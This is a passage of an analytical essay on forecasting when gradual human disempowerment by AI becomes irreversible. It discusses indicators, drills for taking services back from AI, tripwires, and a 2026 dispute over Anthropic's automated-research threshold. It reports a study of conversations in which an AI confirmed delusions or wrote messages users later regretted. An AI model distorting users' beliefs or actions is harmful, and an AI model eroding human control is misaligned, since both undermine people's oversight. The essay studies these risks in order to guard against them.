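Forecasters who can't ask about the point of no return can ask about things that should change as it approaches. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that delegation to AI doesn't by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still have the right to take the decision back, an alternative to use instead, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Each of these can disappear separately, and someone could check each one every year.

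Most existing proposals track how much AI does, which is easier to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, its share of corporate decisions, and the complexity of law.

AI's share of GDP is a poor measure of how far AI has replaced people, because it could stay small even if AI replaced almost everybody. Suppose firms that used to pay $100 billion in wages for bookkeeping now pay $5 billion for AI to do it. AI's measured contribution to GDP rises by only $5 billion, though people have lost $100 billion in income. Measuring AI's share would also require a new category in the national accounts, because money earned by AI now appears mostly as its owners' profits. Labour's share of GDP would show the lost income better.

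Neither share is evidence of permanence. Voters could still tax and regulate an economy in which AI earned 80% of all income. To learn whether they do, a forecaster could ask what happens when a parliament raises the tax. If companies pay the increase, voters still have influence. If governments in three out of three countries withdraw it within a year, voters probably have less.

Counting the corporate decisions that AI makes is hard because somebody has to judge whether a person or the AI made each one. In Laine's story, European employees formally approve decisions that nobody has really considered, so a survey of job titles would show people in charge everywhere. The approval rate doesn't help much either, because a manager who accepts 99% of an AI system's recommendations may not be checking them, or the recommendations may be excellent.

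A better measure would be how many deliberately bad recommendations managers reject. Auditors could slip 100 of them into a company's normal flow, with safeguards to stop anyone from carrying them out. If managers rejected 70 in 2028 and only 20 in 2032, their approval would have become much less meaningful. The test would provide some evidence of people's present ability to take decisions back, but it wouldn't show whether those managers, or newly trained ones, could regain the skill.

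The complexity of law is the weakest of the three as a sign of permanent loss. Tax codes were long and confusing before AI, and AI might make a complicated law easier to understand. A parliament can also repeal a thousand pages in one sentence, although its members may not know what effects the repeal will have. A more informative test would be to give parliamentary lawyers a month to draft an amendment without AI, then have outside experts check whether it does what the lawyers intended. If a larger share of drafts fails each year, lawmakers are losing a way to regain control as well as some of the control they have now.

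### What conversations can show

Sharma and colleagues measured disempowerment in actual use of AI. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, using a system that kept the researchers from reading users' raw messages. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

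The study looked for situational disempowerment, which happens when people's beliefs become inaccurate, their value judgements stop being their own, or their actions stop matching their values. Conversations rarely reveal a person's real values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation had severe potential to distort a person's view of reality if the AI confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information.

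| What the conversation showed | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% for each |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually taken actions that didn't match their values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

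These rates are low, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. They also vary by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Typical cases included users who sent a partner messages written by the AI and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

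The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because the method could detect harm only if signs of it appeared in the same conversation. Someone who regrets a message a week later may never tell the AI. Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgements had actually been distorted, but they warn that some may have gone undetected.

The study provides very little evidence about permanence. It examined single conversations from eight days, so it couldn't show whether anyone later recovered. It also defines disempowerment by what happens to people rather than by what they are able to do. Under this definition, a user who lets an AI write a public comment that misstates their views is disempowered in that situation, even though they could write their own comment tomorrow. A point of no return depends on whether people keep that ability.

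Sharma and colleagues describe the disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive than the kind they study, but they suggest the two are connected. Before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams have let AI shape their judgements, important work could start to reflect values they don't hold. A researcher could test part of this by giving the same policy problem to teams with and without AI, then asking the members a month later whether they still agree with what their team wrote.

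Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This may reflect changes in who sends feedback, so a forecaster shouldn't extrapolate the trend to predict the year when everyone is disempowered. A forecaster could reasonably ask whether the 0.076% figure will exceed 0.15% if Anthropic repeats the December study with the same definitions and rating model. A newer rating model might change the figure by itself.

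Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. User satisfaction is therefore a poor indicator of human influence, and people who have lost some influence may report that things are going well.

### Forecasting failed reversals

Attempts to take decisions back from AI give more direct evidence about whether people can recover control than any measure of how much AI does. A forecaster can ask how many governments will try to return a public service from AI to human staff by 2035, and how many of them will still be running it with human staff two years later.

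The question has to define both a serious attempt and failure. A serious attempt might require a published order, a budget and at least a year of work, which would exclude a minister's speech. If a government brings a service back under human control and later returns it to AI because voters prefer the lower cost, the attempt should not count as a failure, because it showed that people could regain control.

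Proving that recovery is nearly impossible takes many failed attempts. If attempts were independent and each had a 10% chance of success, 28 in a row would still fail slightly more than 5% of the time, so it would take 29 straight failures to rule out a success rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence. If recovery is hard, people may stop trying before then. Even 29 failures would be evidence only about similar attempts, and a better plan might work.

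Governments also choose when to try running a service without AI. Their record will overstate their chances of success in most services if they try only when they expect to succeed, and understate them if they wait for a disaster. Regular drills, such as the yearly week without AI suggested for the tax office, avoid this bias because the date doesn't depend on anyone's confidence. They also produce results while success is still common, so forecasters can compare later failures with them.

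### Making a forecast depend on a policy

An unconditional forecast of recovery doesn't show how much depends on what people choose to do. Critch recognised this about his own 85% forecast, and asked readers to treat it as conditional and to change it if they could.

Forecasters can estimate *V*, a group's best chance of recovery, by giving the probability of recovery under each plan, assuming the group carries it out. If they give 35% under a treaty that limits automated administration, 20% under a tax on AI profits and 6% under present policy, then *V* is at least 35%, provided the estimates are right and the plans are available to the group. The low figure for present policy would be a reason to change the policy.

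Only some of these forecasts can be scored. If no treaty comes into force, the 35% can't be checked against an outcome. At most one of LEAP's scenarios for slow and rapid AI progress will happen, so forecasts for the other can't be scored either. It helps to choose policies that some countries or cities are likely to adopt and others aren't.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about causes. Suppose half of all countries have strong civil services. Of these, 80% pass a law that requires agencies to keep trained human staff, and 60% could take a service back from AI. Of the countries with weak civil services, 20% pass the law and 20% could take a service back. Suppose the law itself has no effect on whether they succeed. A perfect forecaster would still give a 52% chance of success to countries with the law and 28% to those without it, because countries with the law are more likely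 to have strong civil services. A minister who read the difference as the benefit of the law would overestimate it by 24 percentage points.

A government can solve this problem with random assignment. For example, a ministry with 40 regional offices could draw lots to choose 20 that must keep trained staff, then switch off the AI in all 40 for a week. Forecasters could predict the difference between the two groups, which would mostly be due to the policy.

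### A complete question

The question below asks whether people can take back one service from AI.

> Between 1 January 2030 and 31 December 2034, the government of a G20 country may order the agency that pays its main unemployment benefit to decide claims without AI for 30 days. Will the first agency under such an order complete the 30 days and pay at least 90% of valid claims by the legal deadline? The order counts only if the government publishes it before it takes effect, and if AI decided or recommended the outcome of at least half the agency's claims in the previous calendar year. An accidental outage doesn't count. "AI" means any system that learned its behaviour from data, so staff may use databases and fixed formulas. If two orders take effect on the same day, the larger agency counts. The answer is yes if the national audit office reports that the agency reached 90% and that its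 share of wrong payments was no more than twice the previous year's. The answer is no if the agency missed either target, if anyone ended the order early, or if AI decided claims during the 30 days. If the audit office reports nothing within a year, three retired judges, drawn by lot from a list published in 2029, decide by majority. The question is void if no order takes effect by the end of 2034. Forecasters give one probability for an agency that has been legally required for at least two years to decide a tenth of its claims without AI, and another for an agency that has not. Only the probability that matches the agency receives a score.

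The limit on wrong payments prevents an agency from passing by paying every claim without reading it. Other loopholes probably remain. An agency could spend six months clearing its backlog before the order, or borrow experienced staff from the tax office, and pass a test it would fail in an emergency. If a government ran the exercise in only one province, the result would be useful evidence but wouldn't count, much as the suspension of Anthropic's models didn't count for LEAP.

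The question may well be void, because governments have little reason to risk embarrassment. A companion question should therefore ask whether any government will issue such an order. Governments that do are likely to be confident in their staff, so their results would overstate how well other governments would do. The two probabilities also can't show that the legal duty works, since countries with better agencies may be more likely to adopt it.

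A country might run unemployment benefit easily without AI but be unable to run its army or power grid that way, so a forecaster would need similar questions about those.

A "no" wouldn't show that the loss was permanent, because the agency might succeed after two years of retraining. The obvious follow-up question is whether it passes a second test in 2037. If it fails again with trained staff and a proper budget, the loss is more likely to be permanent, although a third plan might still work.

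The resolution rule also depends on a trustworthy audit office. If the auditors use AI to choose and check their sample, they may miss the problem the question is about. The rule could require them to check 200 payments by hand, but that would work only if the office still had people who knew how.

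## Deciding when to act

A government that has a range of dates for its point of no return still has to choose when to act. If the range is 2040 to 2060, starting in 2059 is probably too late, but starting today may use up money and political support on a problem that never occurs. Waiting would narrow the range but leave less time to act.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012), and that once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. In one of his examples, people in 1908 could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

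The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why people learn a technology's effects as it becomes harder to control. A new technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into their economies, and by then they depend on it. In the toy model of human influence, people could likewise estimate their deadline fairly well only once it had arrived.

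A diffuse point of no return can be worse than Collingridge's case. He assumed that people eventually find out what a technology does to them, but in Greaves's secret lock-in the public never finds out.

The dilemma, however, depends on assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act, as *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) argues. The paper also points out that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable. People can try to learn earlier, for example through drills, or try to keep the technology easy to change for longer.

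### Paying to keep an option open

The classic argument for keeping it easy to change course comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974). They consider whether to develop wild land when nobody can undo the development but people will later know more about the land's value. Preserving the land leaves both choices open, so someone who ignores the chance to learn will develop too readily. Economists call what that person overlooks quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

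Suppose a country can dismiss its last human tax officials now, or keep them at a cost of $2 billion for each of two five-year periods. The AI tax systems have a 20% chance of failing in the second period, and a failure without human staff would cost $15 billion. If the government has to decide for both periods today, it should dismiss the officials, because the expected loss of $3 billion is less than the $4 billion in wages.

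Now suppose that after five years the government will know whether the systems are going to fail. It can pay the staff for the first period and then keep them only if it needs them. That costs $2.4 billion on average, less than either of the other plans. The chance to learn is worth $1.6 billion if the government still has its staff and nothing if it has dismissed them. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) describes this kind of value, called quasi-option value, as the value of learning on the condition that people have preserved the thing in question.

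This argument doesn't always favour caution, because some effects of intervening are irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of a fishing fleet, which its owners can't easily convert to another use. In the tax example, if keeping the officials also required a $1 billion training centre that nobody could resell, the plan would cost $3.4 billion on average, and the government should dismiss the officials after all. Other harms are harder to express in money. If a country holds back medical AI for ten years, lifting the restriction won't bring back the patients who died because of it, and a government that takes emergency powers to restrain AI companies may keep those powers.

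A minister who argues from irreversibility has to compare the irreversible losses from acting with those from waiting. The case is stronger for starting with measures that keep an option open and are easy to cancel, such as a yearly drill.

### Four worlds

The toy model can show how much learning helps when the deadline is uncertain. As before, influence starts at 90 points out of 100, and people need three years to organise medium resistance. Erosion is equally likely to be 0, 3, 5 or 8 points a year, and nobody knows which. The deadline for starting to organise is still about year 17 if erosion is 3 points a year, and just before year 5 if it is 5 points. At 8 points, it is already too late.

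In this example, a permanent loss counts as 100 units of harm and a campaign of resistance counts as 20. "Decide in year 3" means people spend three years learning the rate and then resist only where resisting will prevent the loss.

| Plan | 0 points a year | 3 points | 5 points | 8 points | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | Safe, effort wasted | Saved | Saved | Lost despite the effort | 45 |
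| Decide in year 3 | Safe | Saved | Saved | Lost | 35 |
| Decide in year 6 | Safe | Saved | Lost | Lost | 55 |
| Never resist | Safe | Lost | Lost | Lost | 75 |

Starting to resist now avoids permanent loss in three worlds, but in one of them influence wasn't falling, so the effort is wasted. Waiting three years avoids the loss in the same three worlds without the wasted effort. Waiting six years avoids it in only two. Waiting three years is still better than waiting six unless resisting is worse than the permanent loss.

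After three years of measurement, with the same yearly errors as in the earlier example, people would often confuse a rate of 3 points with one of 5. But they would resist at either rate, so they mainly have to tell erosion from no erosion. Suppose they start resisting whenever the measured rate exceeds 1.5 points. If there is no erosion, they start needlessly about 13% of the time. If the true rate is 5 points, they fail to start less than 1% of the time. If it is 3 points, they fail to start about 13% of the time, but they have fourteen more years to notice the erosion.

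The table leaves out one drawback of waiting. In the 5-point world, people who start now regain their 90 points by about year 8, while those who wait three years don't regain them until about year 20. During those extra twelve years, people have less say than they could have had, and some of what happens may be hard to undo.

If the rate stays hidden, people gain nothing by waiting. In year 3 they face the same four worlds as before, with less influence in three of them, and can still only resist in all of them or in none. Resisting in all of them again means an average loss of 45, which rises to 70 if they wait until year 6, so they should start now. A government that says it is waiting for better evidence should be able to name the measurement and the year it expects the result.

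The answer also depends on how quickly people can organise. If organising took one year instead of three, starting now would save all four worlds at an average cost of 20, and waiting three years would lose the fastest one. A society that can organise quickly therefore has more reason to start early, because it can still save a world that a slower society has already lost.

### Why no single step seems worth refusing

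Officials and managers mostly face small decisions about whether to hand one more task to AI, and the case for doing so usually looks good. The table instead represents resistance as one large decision.

In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each week it seems sensible to take the money. If he takes it every time, he ends up with $10 million and in such pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to zero. He can know this in advance, because every week he may try the higher settings before he decides.

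Quinn answered that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will look attractive when he gets there. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman say instead that the man has a vague project, such as living without too much pain. No single step ruins it, just as no single day off stops someone from writing a book. He may therefore take the money at any particular step but not at every step, so he has to stop at some acceptable setting, though no particular one.

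This is a good reply to a manager who asks why the agency should refuse this handover when it accepted the last fifty just like it. The fifty-first doesn't have to be special, as long as the agency needs to stop somewhere in that region. But Tenenbaum and Raffman were writing about one person. A minister who holds office for three years and takes thirty steps out of a thousand can truthfully say that each was permissible, and so can the next thirty ministers. No single minister has failed to stop, which is a reason to write the stopping point into law before anyone reaches it.

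Some of the puzzle disappears if people count the expected cost of each small step. Suppose an agency could hand over 1,000 kinds of decision to AI, each saving $2 million, and that the ability to regain control of the agency is worth $5 billion. If one unknown handover in the thousand will destroy that ability, each has a 0.1% chance of being the one, so each costs $5 million on average. Every handover therefore costs more than it saves, and the agency can see that at the first one. But the saving appears in this year's accounts, and the expected loss doesn't appear anywhere unless somebody has been willing to estimate it.

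### Groups that don't know where the line is

Governments acting together also face the problem that each would like the others to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how an uncertain threshold affects this problem, using 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on up to 20 chips for a common pot. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pot fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Each student also had €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so nobody could lose money overall. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

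When everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight out of ten groups avoided the loss. If all ten members of a group gave 15 chips, each would go home with €32.50, and if nobody gave anything, each would go home with €16. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. Barrett and Dannenberg then made the threshold uncertain by having a spinning wheel set it anywhere from 100 to 200 after the students had contributed. None of the twenty groups that played this way, ten of which also faced an uncertain loss, avoided the loss. Only four gave enough to have any chance of avoiding it, and the highest chance among them was 20%.

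The students understood the danger. When the threshold was uncertain and the loss was €15, they proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips, but then gave only 77. Most gave less than they had pledged.

Two years later, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the width of the range, with ten groups for each width. The third column below, derived from their payoffs, gives the value to a student of buying one more €1 chip inside the range, counting both the reduced risk of losing €15 and the €0.05 payment.

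| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | €15.05 for the 150th chip |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | €1.55 |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | €0.80 |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | €0.55 |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | €0.20 |

In the 145 to 155 row, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Cooperation collapses where a chip is worth less to its buyer than its price, even though it is still worth more than its price to the group. At the widest range, a €1 chip is worth €0.20 to each of ten people, or €2 in total. According to the formula, the dividing line is a range of 15.8 chips.

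Better estimates of a diffuse point of no return may change nothing for a long time. Cutting the range of uncertainty from 100 chips to 20 did not save anyone. Similarly, research that narrowed the estimate of humanity's deadline from a forty-year range to a twenty-year range might have no effect on whether governments cooperate.

The formula also gives some reason for hope, because the dividing line moves with the size of the loss. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would have been at 158 chips, and even the widest range would have been narrow enough for cooperation to be worthwhile. Nobody tested this, and students playing once for small sums are only a rough guide to governments that meet for decades. But the formula suggests that governments could cooperate despite a very uncertain date if they believed the loss would be permanent and enormous, which many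 of them currently don't.

Barrett and Dannenberg think negotiators should stop relying on fear of the threshold and add penalties. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, member countries restricted trade with nonmembers, so staying out cost more than it saved. Governments that agreed to keep human staff who can run essential services could similarly refuse to buy AI-run services from countries that kept none.

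### Three policies

A tripwire is a measured level at which people have promised to act. In the toy model, they might promise to start organising when influence falls below 75 points. Influence falls that far in year 5 if it erodes by 3 points a year, and in year 3 if it erodes by 5, and both worlds survive. Without erosion, measurement errors would have about a 1% chance of setting off the tripwire by mistake over ten years. In the 5-point world, yearly measurements would set it off in time in about 93% of cases. A tripwire at 60 points would save the 3-point world but not the 5-point one, so the right level depends on how long the response takes to organise.

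A tripwire also answers Quinn's puzzle, because people choose the stopping point before they are tempted to go past it. Its weakness is that no one acts until it goes off. If erosion runs at 3 points for five years and then jumps to 8, the tripwire goes off just as the jump comes. By the time people have organised, influence has fallen to 51 points, and at the new rate they would have needed more than 80.

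People can cope better with a jump like that if they increase their effort as measured erosion rises. Suppose they responded to 3 points of erosion by running a campaign at 60% of full strength from year 3. When the jump comes in year 5, they still have about 85 points. They can save themselves if they reach full strength within about a year and a half, and an existing organisation can grow faster than a new one can form. But under this policy, somebody has to ask for a slightly larger budget every year because of a slightly worse number, and people find such requests easy to postpone.

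A government can begin standing protection of the means of reversal without waiting for a measurement. It would keep enough trained staff, spare equipment and legal authority to take services back, and use them in regular drills. In the model, this raises *a*, the strength of resistance. If protection doubles *a* from 0.10 to 0.20, people can spend three years learning the rate and still save all four worlds, including the one lost when *a* was 0.10. Their average cost falls from 35 to 15, so the protection is worthwhile if it costs less than 20, the cost of the whole campaign of resistance.

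Protecting the means of reversal, such as trained staff, has the great advantage that the people funding it don't need to know when the point of no return will come. But it is easy to cut, because the staff have nothing to do in a good year and closing one training centre out of fifty makes no noticeable difference. A tripwire is probably most useful here, tied to these means of reversal instead of to human influence in general. For example, a law might forbid an agency that has failed two drills in a row to hand over any more decisions to AI until it passes one. Officials could check this without agreeing on how to measure human influence, and the tripwire would go off while hiring and training could still fix the problem.

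### A tripwire in use

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI research that speeds up AI research, and events in 2026 tested it. Faster progress in AI could shorten every deadline discussed here, so the threshold is relevant to human influence even though it doesn't measure it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline rate. AI also has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the increase.

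In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR said that the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence, and that it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) included an updated threshold for automated research, so anyone comparing the two reports has to check which threshold each one used.

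Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic also wrote in the private version that a factor above two seemed plausible, and that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

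The final decision came in a prospectus that Anthropic revised twice in fifteen days. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

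By then, outside observers had other estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as before. But METR's team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and different assumptions about its main index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read it alongside Anthropic's policy and judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already crossed the line.

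A threshold of 2 is hard to use when careful people can defend any figure from 1.1 to 2.9. Measurement alone was unlikely to settle which side of it the company was on in July, so the word "expect" is the policy's best feature. Benchmark scores lag behind the pace of research, and a company that waited for them to prove a doubling would respond late.

A rule could use the uncertainty better if its tripwire were a probability. If the estimates have a standard error of 0.3 (a figure invented for this example), an estimate of 1.97 leaves about a 46% chance that the true factor is above 2. A company that had promised to act once that chance reached 20% would have acted at an estimate of 1.75, avoiding any argument about whether 1.97 counts as less than 2.

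But acting on expectation makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. The redactions covered forecasts for future models. The prospectus doesn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. A company that doesn't have to disclose its forecasts could decide that it doesn't expect to cross a line it would rather not cross. Letting an outside evaluator make the forecast, or at least publish its own probability, would reduce that risk.

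A tripwire also depends on what people have promised to do when it goes off. Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch both staff and AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and assess its models more systematically. It was still working out the implications when it announced that it had met the threshold. Its policy contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic is in the same position as a student in Barrett and Dannenberg's game who would give 20 chips if everybody else did.

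### Naming a threshold, and passing it

The Anthropic case also shows that a numerical threshold makes a company's claims easier to dispute. Because the policy contained a number, METR could compare 1.97 with it and object to how the company had described the result. Investors received three successive accounts of how close the company was to the threshold. If the policy had promised only to respond to "significant" acceleration, there would have been much less to dispute.

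Some experimental evidence supports naming a threshold even when nobody knows where it is. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared groups that faced a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 chips with groups that faced none. Groups without a threshold gave 49 chips on average, and groups with an uncertain one gave 77. Even so, nine of the ten groups with an uncertain threshold were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93% chance of it. In the climate negotiations that the game represents, though, every cut in emissions does some good. Preserving any amount of human influence does some good too, if partial losses of it matter.

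Politicians might be tempted to turn an uncertain range into a firm date, since the students did well when they knew the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg suspect that climate negotiators wanted their threshold to come from science because one chosen by politicians would not have been credible. Governments can make a chosen threshold matter by attaching a penalty to it, as the Montreal Protocol did. They shouldn't claim that a climate or AI disaster will follow on a set date, because people will stop listening when the date passes and nothing happens.

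A passed date can also have the opposite effect and lead people to conclude that there is no point in trying. The experiments don't show how common this is, because each game ended as soon as the group learned the outcome. But the reasoning is usually poor. In the 8-point world, people who start medium resistance now can't prevent the loss, but they keep some influence until about year 20, whereas people who do nothing have none after year 11. Nine more years of partial influence would matter a good deal to the people living through them, and would give them more time to find a remedy that nobody had listed.

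A judgment that it is "too late" may also be wrong, because the estimate behind it is uncertain. In the four-world example, resisting causes a loss of 20 but could prevent a loss of 100, so it is worth trying whenever it raises the chance of avoiding the larger loss by more than 20 percentage points. If the larger loss were a hundred times the smaller one, the threshold would be one percentage point. There may be other good reasons to set the tolerance in a definition of the point of no return at 10% or 1%, but anyone deciding whether to give up should first work out the ratio of the smaller loss to the larger. That ratio will usually be very small when the larger loss would last as long as humanity does.

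Governments can reduce the danger by announcing which option has expired instead of declaring that time is up. For example, a government could say, "After this year, ordinary legislation will probably not be enough." People would then know to prepare something stronger, and the government could still issue another warning the following year.
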